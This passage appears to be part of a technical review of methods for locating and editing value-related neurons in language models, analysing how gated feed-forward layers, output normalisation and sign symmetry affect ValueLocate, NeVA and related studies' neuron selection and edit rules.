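Their 26,334 queries are the opening messages of real conversations between people and chatbots, filtered for relevance to Schwartz's values. For the prompted condition, they combined five templates with 100 wordings of each value's definition to make 500 versions of the instruction per value, and picked one at random for each query. They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response expressed the value. In a sample of 300 responses, its judgements matched human annotators' in 91.5% of cases.

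Real queries avoid the artificial style of generated sentences, but they don't control for context as ConVA's pairs do. In an example for achievement, the response that expresses the value answers a question about increasing one's salary, while the response that doesn't express it answers a question about how to stop tying self-worth to productivity. Averaging over thousands of queries removes accidental differences between them, but not systematic ones. If questions about careers usually lead to answers that express achievement, the direction for achievement will partly represent careers.

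To separate what the intrinsic and prompted directions share from what distinguishes them, Han and colleagues place the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main axes of a set of vectors:

$$[\,d_{\text{int}},\; d_{\text{prompt}}\,] = U \Sigma R^{\top}$$

The first column of $U$ is the shared axis, the line that best fits both vectors. The second column is perpendicular to it and captures how the two vectors differ. The intrinsic-unique axis points along this second column towards the intrinsic direction, and the prompted-unique axis points the opposite way.

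For example, suppose the intrinsic direction is (0.87, 0.5) and the prompted direction is (0.87, −0.5), which have equal length and are 60 degrees apart. The shared axis is (1, 0), halfway between them, the intrinsic-unique axis is (0, 1) and the prompted-unique axis is (0, −1). If the lengths differ, the shared axis moves towards the longer vector. If the prompted direction were twice as long, the shared axis would be only 7 degrees from it and 53 degrees from the intrinsic direction, so "shared" would be a misleading name. The formula uses the two directions at their original lengths, so a difference in length could affect the results.

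Han and colleagues locate neurons by projecting each output weight vector onto the plane that contains both directions. They rank neurons by the length of this projection and keep the top 15%, a far larger share than in NeVA. Ranking by length gives a different order from ranking by cosine similarity. In the two-neuron layer, the projections onto the value direction have lengths of 0.5 and 1, so neuron 2 ranks first. NeVA ranks neuron 1 first because all of its output lies along the value direction. Ranking by length favours neurons with a large effect on the value per unit of activation, even if they have larger effects on other things.

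Each neuron that passes this filter joins the class of its nearest axis if its projection is less than 30 degrees from that axis. In the same example, a neuron with projection (0.9, 0.3) is 18 degrees from the shared axis and counts as shared. One with projection (0.5, 0.5) is 45 degrees from two axes and joins no class. A neuron with projection (−0.9, 0.3), which points away from the shared axis, also joins no class, though NeVA would keep it as a neuron that opposes the value.

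If the projections pointed in random directions, each class would receive a sixth of the neurons and half would remain unclassified. On Qwen2.5-7B, Han and colleagues found more shared neurons than neurons of either unique class. They repeated the analysis with the top 1%, 15% and 30% of neurons and with limits of 15, 30 and 45 degrees. The shared class was always the largest, though its size varied from 5,663 to 36,929 neurons depending on the settings. Some evidence also suggests that the shared axes reflect values rather than an accidental overlap. On the same model, the shared axes for the ten values form an arrangement that resembles Schwartz's circle, while the contrast axes don't.

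Han and colleagues tested whether the classes affect behaviour by multiplying the activations of the neurons in one class by a fixed factor and leaving all others unchanged. They located the neurons using English responses, then gave the questionnaire in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. The table shows the change in the target value's score, averaged over the ten values, first in English and then across all five languages.

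| Model and factor | Shared | Intrinsic-unique | Prompted-unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 7 | +1.28 / +1.44 | +0.03 / +0.39 | +0.66 / +0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 | +1.07 / +0.72 | +0.43 / +0.47 | +0.59 / +0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2 | +0.34 / −0.44 | +0.35 / −0.44 | +0.39 / −0.37 |

On the two larger models, shared neurons had the largest effect and intrinsic-unique neurons the smallest. This may be partly because there are more shared neurons, unless the classes were the same size in this test. Oddly, scaling the intrinsic-unique neurons in Qwen2.5-7B did almost nothing in English, the language used to find them, but raised French scores by 1.03 points. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the three classes had nearly the same effect in English, and all of them lowered the average across languages. The division therefore has little practical meaning in that model, at least at this strength.

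Steering with the directions themselves gives similar results on Qwen2.5-7B. Han and colleagues removed the part of each direction that lies along the other. Averaged over the five languages, the remainder of the prompted direction raised scores by 1.62 points, compared with 2.21 for the whole direction. The remainder of the intrinsic direction raised them by only 0.47 points, compared with 1.74 for the whole. The prompted direction evidently contains something that the intrinsic one lacks. That something is partly about values, but it also includes a general tendency to comply with instructions. This adds to the concerns about ValueLocate's role-play prompts.

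### Cost, data and blind spots

Using output weights to find value neurons saves computation only if the direction takes little computation to estimate. NeVA meets this condition, since Yang and colleagues report that training the probe for one value takes less than 20 minutes on a graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. Han and colleagues use the same kind of weights but far more text. If every query runs once without an instruction and once for each of the ten values, the model has to write about 290,000 responses and another model has to judge them, which is much more work than running ValueLocate on its 15,000 questions.

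A new model's output weights come with the download, but researchers must estimate the value directions again because separately trained models use the coordinates of the residual stream differently. They can reuse ConVA's pairs, since these are only input to the model. The approach of Han and colleagues needs responses from the new model itself, which takes more work but keeps the direction closer to the text that model generates.

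One hundred pairs may not always be enough. Jin and colleagues found them sufficient for every value they tested, but when they used only 80% of the data on Qwen2.5-14B, ConVA's success rate fell by about 13% to 40% for achievement and power, though it did not fall for hedonism or stimulation. Since removing 20 pairs can lower the success rate this much, adding more pairs might still improve the directions for achievement and power. Anyone who applies NeVA to a new model could check whether they have enough pairs by estimating the direction from several random subsets and measuring how much the selected neurons overlap.

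A weight score also doesn't measure whether a neuron is ever active, and an activation score doesn't measure what the neuron adds to the stream. The table below illustrates this with hypothetical neurons. The second column gives the average activation on texts that express the value, then on texts that don't. The third gives how much one unit of activation adds along the value direction.

| Neuron | Average activation | Output along the value direction | Contribution to the difference |
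|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 2 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

Only neuron C both activates in response to the value and moves the residual stream towards the value direction. A weight score would select neuron A, but its activation is zero, so multiplying it has no effect. An activation score would select neuron B, whose output is unrelated to the value direction.

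The last column combines the two kinds of information. In models that add the feed-forward output to the residual stream unchanged, the difference of means at a given layer is a sum of contributions from all the earlier parts of the network. The contribution of neuron $k$ along the value direction is

$$c_k = (\bar a_k^{+} - \bar a_k^{-}) \, \frac{o_k \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

where $\bar a_k^{+}$ and $\bar a_k^{-}$ are its average activations on the two kinds of text. Calculating this for ConVA's pairs would require running the model on only 200 short texts per value and recording the activations, so it would keep most of NeVA's cost advantage.

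Whether a search should select neuron D depends on its purpose. D is equally active on both kinds of text, so it doesn't contribute to the difference between them, but doubling its activation would still push the stream towards the value. This makes it useful for editing, even though it isn't part of how the model normally expresses the value. NeVA would select neurons like D, so a successful edit is stronger evidence that the selected neurons can influence the value than that the model normally uses them to express it.

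Even the combined score measures only direct contributions. A neuron in an early layer may add nothing along the value direction but activate later neurons that add to it. Gradient-based methods can detect such indirect effects because they track a neuron's influence through the rest of the network, but they require the heavier computation that ValueLocate and NeVA are both designed to avoid.

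## What gated layers and normalisation change

The formulas in the value studies give each neuron one set of input weights, but neurons in the gated layers of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models have two. Gemma 2 models also rescale the layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. These differences affect which neurons a method selects, whether it labels them as supporting or opposing a value, and how much an edit changes the model's behaviour.

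### Two sets of input weights

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single input matrix of the feed-forward layer with two. The activation of neuron $k$ becomes

$$a_k = \phi(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $g_k$ the neuron's gate weights, $u_k$ its linear weights and $\phi$ a non-linear function. The first factor is the gate and the second is the linear term. As before, the layer's output is the sum of $a_k o_k$ over all neurons, where $o_k$ is the output weight vector. Two versions are common:

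- **SwiGLU** uses Swish, also known as SiLU: $\phi(z) = z / (1 + e^{-z})$.
- **GeGLU** uses GELU: $\phi(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Swish and GELU are both close to $z$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. In between, Swish falls as low as −0.28 and GELU as low as −0.17.

Shazeer compared the versions in 12-layer models with equal numbers of parameters. A gated neuron has three weight vectors instead of two, so the gated layers had 2,048 neurons and the ordinary ones had 3,072. The gated models still predicted missing text better, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GeGLU, compared with 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement, but developers widely adopted the design. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama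 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use SwiGLU, while Gemma models use GeGLU.

The table shows four cases for a SwiGLU neuron.

| Gate input $g_k \cdot x$ | Gate | Linear term | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 |

A ReLU neuron can only add its output weight vector to the residual stream or do nothing. A gated neuron can also subtract it, and can do so strongly while its gate is positive, as in the second row.

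*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examined the weights of 12 gated models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In most neurons the gate weights and the linear weights are almost perpendicular. If the input $x$ had no preferred direction, the linear term would then be negative half the time when the gate is positive. Real inputs are less random, and some neurons use two perpendicular vectors to detect the same thing. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with gate weights (1, 0) and linear weights (0, 1) gives a strong positive activation only when both coordinates are positive, although its gate is positive whenever the first coordinate is positive.

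Gerstner and Schütze also studied individual neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One of them promotes the word "when" through negative activations, so a search for positive activations would miss it. In another, even the small negative values of Swish matter. When "again" is a plausible next word, the gate is slightly negative, the linear term is positive, and the resulting negative activation makes "again" more likely. They picked these neurons from the last layers because they expected them to be easy to interpret, so the examples don't show how common such behaviour is in the middle layers, where ValueLocate and NeVA find their value neurons.

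### What "above zero" means in a gated layer

In a ReLU model, ValueLocate's sum over tokens would be above zero for most neurons under both a value and its reversal. With Swish the sum can be negative, but it depends heavily on tokens to which the neuron barely responds. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, the recorded number is the gate, and the gate input is 3 on four tokens, so the gate is 2.86 on each. If the input is −1 on the other 196 tokens, the sum is about −41. If it is −5 on those tokens, the sum is about +5, because Swish is closer to zero at −5 than at −1. ValueLocate counts the neuron as active only in the second case, although the neuron responds strongly to the same four tokens in both. A character description that slightly shifts the neuron's input on ordinary tokens could therefore change the frequency a lot.

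If the recorded number is the product, positive and negative terms partly cancel when summed. Many neurons would then have a positive sum on about half of the prompts, the rate at which a gap of more than 3 percentage points is most likely to arise by chance.

ValueExploration checks each token separately, so it avoids the problem with sums. A gate is positive exactly when its input is positive, so a test on the gate treats the first two rows of the table as the same. A neuron's gate might be positive on 12% of tokens in texts about justice and 12% in texts about freedom. If the linear term is positive in the first set and negative in the second, the neuron has opposite effects on the stream, but its entropy score does not reflect this. A test on the product would distinguish these cases, but it would also count a product of 0.001 as fully active, and an almost closed gate produces many such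 small values.

The papers don't make clear whether the researchers recorded the gate or the product. Su and colleagues, Hu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues all write the activation as a non-linear function of one linear term. Taken literally, this formula describes the gate, but it could also be a simplified way of writing the product. Reproducing the results requires checking the code. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the three weight matrices Gate-Proj, Up-Proj and Down-Proj. In these terms, the gate is the output of Gate-Proj after the non-linear function, and the product is the input to Down-Proj.

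Whether an edit targets the gate or the product makes no difference in the simplest cases. Setting the gate to zero also sets the product to zero, and doubling one doubles the other. For a given set of neurons, Hu and colleagues' results from switching neurons off would therefore be the same either way. The choice matters for edits that depend on the activation's sign, such as NeVA's, because the gate's sign does not determine whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output weight vector.

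### The same neuron with opposite signs

Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both a gated neuron's linear weights and its output weight vector doesn't change what the neuron adds to the residual stream, because the activation and the vector it multiplies both change sign. Training usually starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, so which of the two equivalent forms a neuron takes is a matter of chance.

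Output weights alone are not enough to determine whether a gated neuron supports a value, because the neuron's activation can be negative. For example, a neuron might have an average activation of 1.5 on texts that express security and 0.5 on other texts, and add 0.2 along the value direction per unit of activation. It then contributes (1.5 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.2 to the difference between the texts. Its mirror image has average activations of −1.5 and −0.5 and adds −0.2 per unit, so it contributes (−1.5 + 0.5) × −0.2, which is also 0.2. NeVA would still label the original as aligned with security and the mirror image as opposed to it.

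The next table shows what happens to the result of each locating method when a neuron changes to its mirror image.

| Method | Is the neuron still selected? | Does its label change? |
|---|---|---|
| ValueLocate, gate recorded | Yes | No |
| ValueLocate, product recorded | Yes | Supporting and opposing swap |
| ValueExploration, gate recorded | Yes | No |
| ValueExploration, product recorded | Not always | Possibly |
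| NeVA | Yes | Aligned and opposed swap |
| Han and colleagues' classes | Not always | Intrinsic-unique and prompted-unique swap |

ValueExploration is especially fragile when it uses the product as the activation. A neuron whose activation is above zero on 12% of tokens for one value and 1% for each of the other eleven has an entropy of 1.84. Its mirror image has frequencies of 88% and 99%, which give an entropy of about 2.48, almost the maximum. The two neurons do the same thing, but the method would treat only the first as selective.

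The symmetry also complicates the classes that Han and colleagues use. Because the intrinsic-unique and prompted-unique axes point in opposite directions, reversing a neuron's signs moves it from one class to the other. A neuron that lies along the shared axis falls in the shared class with one choice of signs and in no class with the other, so the shared class probably contains only about half of the neurons that belong in it.

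If chance decides the signs, the intrinsic-unique and prompted-unique neurons should be similar groups on average. Yet in Qwen2.5-7B, scaling up the prompted-unique neurons raised English questionnaire scores far more than scaling up the intrinsic-unique ones. A few very active neurons that fell into one class by chance might explain the gap, but the gap is weak evidence that the two classes have different functions. Han and colleagues' steering results don't have this problem with signs, because the texts determine which way a value direction points.

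They also rank neurons by the length of a projection, and length is partly arbitrary too. Doubling the linear weights and halving the output weight vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged but halves its score. NeVA's cosine similarity ignores length, so it avoids this problem.

### Neurons that amplify what is already there

Some neurons can push a value either up or down, depending on the input. Gerstner and Schütze found that in about a quarter of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, the output weight vector lies close to one of the directions the neuron reads. The share reaches about half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are what they call conditional enrichment neurons, in which the linear and output weight vectors point in similar directions while the gate weights point elsewhere. When the gate is positive, such a neuron adds more of whatever is already present along the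 output direction.

Suppose the first coordinate of the stream tracks security, and a neuron has linear weights (1, 0), output weights (0.5, 0) and a gate of 1. If the first coordinate is 2, the activation is 2 and the neuron adds 1 to that coordinate. If the coordinate is −2, the activation is −2 and the neuron subtracts 1. Doubling the activation doubles both effects, so an answer would move further in the direction it already leans, whether towards security or risk.

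Both kinds of locating method could select this neuron, because its output weights align with the value direction and its activation tends to be positive under the value and negative under the reversal. The neuron is clearly relevant to security, but the label "supports security" is wrong. Editing it can still raise security if the edit accounts for the sign of the activation. Comparing the linear weights with the output weights would identify such neurons without running the model.

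Findings about neurons in older models may not carry over to gated models either. Neurons that remove a direction they detect occur mainly in the later layers of gated models, but earlier research on GPT-2, which has no gates, found them mostly in early layers.

### When the layer normalises its output

Transformers normalise vectors to keep their size under control during training. Most of the models discussed here use RMSNorm, which divides a vector $y$ by its root mean square $r$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain:

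$$N(y) = \gamma \odot \frac{y}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of coordinates, $\gamma$ is the list of gains and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The place where a model applies this step varies:

| What the feed-forward layer normalises | Models |
|---|---|
| Input only | Llama 1 to 3, Mistral 7B, Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, first Gemma |
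| Input and output | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, GLM-4 |
| Output only | OLMo 2 |

Most of this grouping comes from *LayerRoPE* (2026), a study of normalisation in 16 models, while *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) adds Gemma 3. The placement changed within the Gemma family. *Gemma* (2024) describes normalising only the input of each attention and feed-forward layer, while *Gemma 2* (2024) describes normalising both input and output. *Peri-LN* (2025) groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2, but the OLMo 2 developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), describes normalising outputs instead of inputs.

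When a model normalises only the input, each neuron's contribution enters the residual stream unchanged. Han and colleagues state this condition when they introduce their formula, but they also test Gemma-2-9B, which doesn't meet it. Su and colleagues use that model as well. In Gemma 2, the contribution of neuron $k$ to the stream is

$$\frac{a_k}{r}\,(\gamma \odot o_k)$$

Because $r$ depends on the output of the whole layer, editing one neuron changes the contributions of all the others. In the two-neuron layer from the first section, the output weight vectors are (0.5, 0) and (−1, 2), the activations are 2 and 1, and the first coordinate tracks security. To illustrate this effect, the table gives the layer's output for several edits, with both gains set to 1.

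| Edit | Output without normalisation | Output with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 2) | (0, 1.41) |
| Double neuron 1 | (1, 2) | (0.63, 1.26) |
| Silence neuron 2 | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| Multiply neuron 1 by 10 | (9, 2) | (1.38, 0.31) |

With output normalisation, silencing neuron 2 raises security more than twice as much as doubling neuron 1 does, although the two edits have equal effects without it. Doubling neuron 1 also lowers the second coordinate, even though neuron 1 contributes nothing to it. However large the activation of neuron 1 becomes, the first coordinate of the output cannot exceed 1.41, and a very strong edit mostly shrinks the rest of the layer's output. In a real layer with thousands of neurons, a modest edit would change $r$ much less than it does here.

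The gains affect locating neurons as well as editing them. With gains of 2 and 0.5, neuron 2's output weight vector is effectively (−2, 1) instead of (−1, 2), and its cosine similarity with the security direction goes from −0.45 to −0.89. For a value direction along (1, 1), the similarity would go from 0.32 to −0.32, so the neuron would change from aligned to opposed.

This matters more in Gemma 2 the more the gains differ within a layer, since equal gains leave cosine similarities unchanged. *LayerRoPE* reports that about 99% of coordinates in Llama-2-7B's input normalisation follow nearly the same path from layer to layer, with a few extreme exceptions. If Gemma 2's output gains were similar, the correction would be small for most neurons. But *LayerRoPE* also shows that Gemma 2's output gains grow with depth, so ranking neurons across layers by projection length without including the gains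 would underrate those in later layers.

### Adapting the locating methods

The following changes come from the algebra of the layers, so they would still need testing on real models.

In a gated layer, a neuron's input to Down-Proj is the product of its gate and its linear term. This product multiplies the neuron's output weight vector, so it should be the default measurement for scoring and for any edit that depends on sign. Recording the gate as well shows whether a small product comes from a closed gate or a weak linear term.

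**Researchers can combine the sign of the activation with the sign of the output.** The contribution score from the previous section does this, since both of its factors change sign when a neuron is replaced by its mirror image, leaving their product the same. A frequency score can instead count strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately, using a threshold well away from zero. This gives each neuron one score for what it adds and another for what it subtracts. Before measuring angles for Han and colleagues' classes, researchers could reverse the output weight vector of every neuron whose average activation on the value texts is negative.

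**Apply the output gains before comparing directions.** In Gemma 2, this means replacing $o_k$ with $\gamma \odot o_k$ wherever a method compares output weights with a value direction. Gemma 2 multiplies by one plus the stored number, so the stored gains need 1 added to them first. For the contribution score, each activation must also be divided by $r$ for its token:

$$c_k = \left(\overline{\left(\frac{a_k}{r}\right)}^{+} - \overline{\left(\frac{a_k}{r}\right)}^{-}\right)\frac{(\gamma \odot o_k)\cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

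As before, bars denote averages over the two kinds of text, and $d$ is the value direction. The gains of the input normalisation can be folded into the gate and linear weights, so they matter only when a method compares a neuron's input weights with a direction in the residual stream.

The same multiplier can move the residual stream by different amounts in Llama and Gemma 2. Comparing edit strengths by the change along the value direction, measured after the output normalisation, is therefore fairer than comparing them by the multiplier.

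**A reported feed-forward dimension may be twice the number of neurons in a gated layer.** The Gemma 2 report gives 18,432 for the 2-billion-parameter model, but the matching configuration in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* has 9,216. The smaller number must be the neuron count, because 18,432 gated neurons in each of 26 layers would need about 3.3 billion parameters, and the model has only 2.0 billion outside its word embeddings. The larger number apparently covers the gate and linear matrices together. Selecting the top 3% of neurons therefore gives about 276 per layer, not 553.

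## How a located neuron is edited

The value studies use four rules to edit the neurons they locate, and two rules can push the same neuron in opposite directions.

The direct effect of an edit is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the neuron's overlap with the value direction $d$, meaning the amount that one unit of activation adds along that direction:

$$q = \frac{o \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

If an edit changes the activation from $a$ to $a'$, the residual stream moves along the value direction by $(a' - a)\,q$. This holds for Llama and Qwen models, which add the feed-forward output to the stream unchanged.

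### Four rules and one example

The simplest rule is to set a neuron's activation $a$ to zero, so $a' = 0$. Hu and colleagues do this to every neuron that ValueExploration links to a value. Han and colleagues instead multiply the activations of one class of neurons by a constant $c$ greater than 1, so $a' = c\,a$.

ValueLocate treats supporting and opposing neurons differently. To strengthen a value, Su and colleagues use

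$$a' = \begin{cases} \min(0, a) & \text{if } \delta \le -3\% \\ a & \text{if } -3\% < \delta < 3\% \\ a\,(1 + \gamma\delta) & \text{if } \delta \ge 3\% \end{cases}$$

$\delta$ is the neuron's activation frequency under the value minus its frequency under the reversal, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor, set to 2 in the main experiments. The first line sets positive activations of opposing neurons to zero and leaves negative activations unchanged. To weaken a value, the method suppresses the supporting neurons and amplifies the opposing ones.

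NeVA also takes account of the sign of the activation. Yang and colleagues use

$$a' = a\,\bigl(1 + \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\operatorname{sign}(s)\,\beta\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output weight vector and the value direction, and $\beta$ is the strength of the edit.

The table applies each rule to activations of +2 and −2, since activations in gated layers can be positive or negative. Supporting or aligned neurons have an overlap of 0.5, and opposing neurons have an overlap of −0.5. The constant is 2, ValueLocate's $\delta$ is 0.05 (−0.05 for the opposing neuron) and NeVA's strength is 0.9. The last column gives the movement along the value direction, first for +2 and then for −2.

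| Rule and neuron | +2 becomes | −2 becomes | Movement towards the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing, supporting | 0 | 0 | −1 / +1 |
| Constant scaling, supporting | 4 | −4 | +1 / −1 |
| ValueLocate, supporting | 2.2 | −2.2 | +0.1 / −0.1 |
| ValueLocate, opposing | 0 | −2 | +1 / 0 |
| NeVA, aligned | 3.8 | −0.2 | +0.9 / +0.9 |
| NeVA, opposed | 0.2 | −3.8 | +0.9 / +0.9 |

Zeroing and constant scaling have opposite effects, and both effects reverse when the activation is negative. Constant scaling strengthens the neuron's existing effect, so it promotes a value only if the neuron's contributions to that value are positive overall. ValueLocate's amplification has the same weakness, because it makes a negative activation more negative. Only NeVA moves the residual stream towards the value in all four cases.

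### Is zeroing meaningless for values?

Su and colleagues note that earlier studies usually tested neurons by deactivating them, but argue that this would be "meaningless" for value neurons. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that lacking a value is different from holding the opposite one. Deactivating a model's conservation neurons would not necessarily make it favour openness to change, whereas a model may fail to recall a fact once the neurons for it are deactivated.

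Hu and colleagues test neurons mainly by zeroing them. They switch off the neurons for a value and measure how far the model's support falls for the choice in a dilemma that upholds that value. The model states its support for each choice as a percentage, a measure they chose because safety training makes it hard to change the model's value-driven behaviour directly. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B, the largest drops were mostly for the value whose neurons they had switched off.

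General damage to the model could also lower support. If a model gives the value-upholding choice 80% support, any edit that makes its answers random will pull the average towards 50%. But random answers should lower support for other values too, so the pattern of drops suggests that zeroing did more than damage the model.

The two groups also tested different things. Zeroing a neuron shows whether the model relies on it for its present behaviour, while amplifying it shows whether the neuron can push the model beyond that behaviour. Dai and colleagues did both with knowledge neurons, and zeroing lowered the probability of the correct answer about as much as amplification raised it. Zeroing can help strengthen a value only when the selected neurons suppress that value.

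ValueLocate deactivates opposing neurons by replacing each activation $a$ with $\min(0, a)$, which sets positive activations to zero. If $a$ is the output of the gate, this deactivates the neuron almost completely, because the gate's output can be only slightly negative.

### Which half of ValueLocate's rule does the work?

The size of ValueLocate's amplification depends on whether $\delta$ enters the formula as a fraction or a percentage. Su and colleagues define activation frequency as a share of prompts between 0 and 1, and they write the cut-off as both 3% and 0.03. Read literally, $\delta$ is therefore a fraction. With $\gamma = 2$, a neuron at the cut-off would have its activation multiplied by 1.06, and a neuron with a difference of 0.05 by 1.10. Even a difference of 0.20 would increase a neuron's activation by only 40%.

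If $\delta$ were a percentage, the multiplier would be 7 at the cut-off and 11 for a difference of 5 points, which would turn an activation of 2 into 22 instead of 2.2. The published formula supports the smaller numbers, but anyone reproducing the results should check the code.

Under the fractional reading, suppression changes a neuron's activation much more than amplification does. In the example, amplifying the supporting neuron adds 0.2 to its activation, while suppressing the opposing neuron removes 2. Unless the supporting neurons are far more numerous or active, most of the direct effect of "strengthening" a value would come from switching off neurons that oppose it.

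However, the value scores rose as Su and colleagues increased $\gamma$, which appears only in the amplifying half of the rule. Amplification must therefore contribute to the effect. Setting $\gamma$ to zero would show how much of the effect suppression produces by itself.

The rule can also treat a gated neuron and its mirror image differently, even though the two do the same thing. Suppose ValueLocate uses the product of the gate and the linear term, and a supporting neuron has an activation of +2. The rule raises that activation to 2.2. Its mirror image has an activation of −2 and counts as opposing, so the rule leaves it at −2.

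### Why NeVA always pushes towards the value

Multiplying out NeVA's formula gives a simpler form. Since $a \cdot \operatorname{sign}(a)$ is the size of the activation, $|a|$,

$$a' - a = \beta\,|a|\,\operatorname{sign}(s)$$

The cosine similarity $s$ and the overlap $q$ have the same sign, because they differ only by the length of the output weight vector. Multiplying the change in activation by the overlap therefore gives

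$$(a' - a)\,q = \beta\,|a|\,\operatorname{sign}(s)\,q = \beta\,|a|\,|q|$$

None of the three factors can be negative when the strength is positive. In the example, the movement is 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.9 in every case. The edit does not change inactive neurons, because an activation of zero gives no movement. At a strength of 1, NeVA doubles every contribution that favours the value and removes every contribution that opposes it. Above 1, it would turn opposing contributions into favourable ones.

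This rule suits gated layers. A neuron and its mirror image have opposite labels and opposite activations, so NeVA multiplies both by the same number. But if NeVA used the sign of the gate instead of the product, the edit could move the stream further from the value. With a gate of 1.76 and a product of −5.28, for example, it would multiply an aligned neuron's activation by 1.9.

The guarantee covers only the direct effect within one layer. Later layers respond to the changed stream and may counteract the edit. The guarantee also fails in models such as Gemma 2, which normalise the layer's output before adding it to the stream. Suppose a layer's output is (1, 0), the value direction is (1, 0), and NeVA's edit adds (0.1, 1). Without normalisation, the first coordinate rises from 1 to 1.1. With normalisation and gains of 1, it falls from 1.41 to 1.05, because the edit enlarges the whole output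 and normalisation scales it back down. Yang and colleagues tested only Llama and Qwen models, so their results do not show how often this happens in practice.

Each neuron mostly moves the residual stream in directions other than the value direction. A neuron with a cosine similarity of 0.05, for example, moves the stream about 20 times as far perpendicular to the value direction as along it. Yang and colleagues describe the edit as adjusting contributions without introducing new directions, which is true of each neuron separately. But changing thousands of contributions by different amounts can move the stream in a direction that no single neuron represents.

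Editing many neurons reduces this problem if their sideways pushes are unrelated, because they then partly cancel. Suppose every selected neuron has a cosine similarity of 0.05 and the edit changes its contribution by one unit. With 10 neurons, the stream moves 0.5 units towards the value and about 3.2 units sideways. With 430 neurons, roughly the number NeVA selects in a layer of Llama-3-8B, it moves 21.5 units towards the value and about 20.7 sideways. This partial cancelling may be one reason NeVA needs far more neurons than the phrase "a small set" suggests. The sideways movement can affect other values or the quality of the text.

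### Dose and response

The formula predicts that NeVA's direct push grows in proportion to the strength, but the model's answers may not change at the same rate. The table shows the results for achievement on Llama-3-8B, with 3% of the neurons selected in each edited layer.

| Strength | Answers favouring achievement | Grammatical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 100% |
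| 0.7 | 47% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 98% |

Yang and colleagues also report 26% at a strength of 0.5, close to the 28% they obtained by steering with ConVA. The overall rise is clear, but each percentage comes from 100 questions, so a result near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The small steps and the apparent plateau between 0.7 and 0.9 could be noise.

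Selecting more neurons also raises the success rate, so the two settings can partly replace each other. With the chosen settings (3% of neurons and a strength of 0.9), the success rate was 52%. Selecting 4% of neurons raised it to 63%, and increasing the strength to 1.0 instead raised it to 61%. With either change, 98% of answers were grammatical.

Yang and colleagues edited random neurons as a control, and this had little effect. The comparison is demanding because NeVA's rule uses each neuron's own sign, so editing even random neurons pushes the model towards the value. Their overlaps with the value are apparently too small for this to have much effect.

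With ValueLocate, scores rose steadily with far fewer edited neurons, between 10 and 50 per dimension. Su and colleagues ran that test with $\gamma = 2$ on all four of their models. Fifty neurons are about 0.01% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, while NeVA edits roughly 6,900 neurons in a model of the same size.

That response is surprisingly large if amplification adds only 6% to 10% to most activations. The tested neurons might have had unusually large differences, or suppression might account for most of the effect. The result would also be easier to explain if $\delta$ were read as a percentage.

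The random control in this test is harder to interpret than NeVA's. Su and colleagues write that they applied "the same manipulations" to random neurons, but ValueLocate's formula leaves neurons with a $\delta$ between −3% and 3% unchanged, and most random neurons fall in that range. The control is informative only if the random neurons received the same multipliers as the selected ones, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

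Stronger steering does not always work better. When Han and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the prompted value directions, doubling the multiplier from 2 to 4 reduced the average gain on the English questionnaire from 1.73 to 1.02 points. In Chinese, a gain of 1.36 became a loss of 1.71. A neuron edit could overshoot in the same way, so several strengths are worth testing.

### Temporary and permanent edits

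All four groups edit activations while the model runs. This makes an edit easy to switch off or vary between users, but it requires software that can intervene inside the model. Writing the edit into the weights removes that requirement, but the edit then applies to every prompt.

Constant scaling can be permanent because multiplying the activation has the same effect as multiplying the output weight vector:

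$$(c\,a)\,o = a\,(c\,o)$$

A researcher can multiply the output weights of the selected neurons by $c$ once and save the model, which has the same effect as multiplying the neurons' activations by $c$ every time the model runs. Zeroing the neurons means setting $c$ to 0. The equivalence also holds in Gemma 2, because normalisation comes after the neurons' contributions have been added together.

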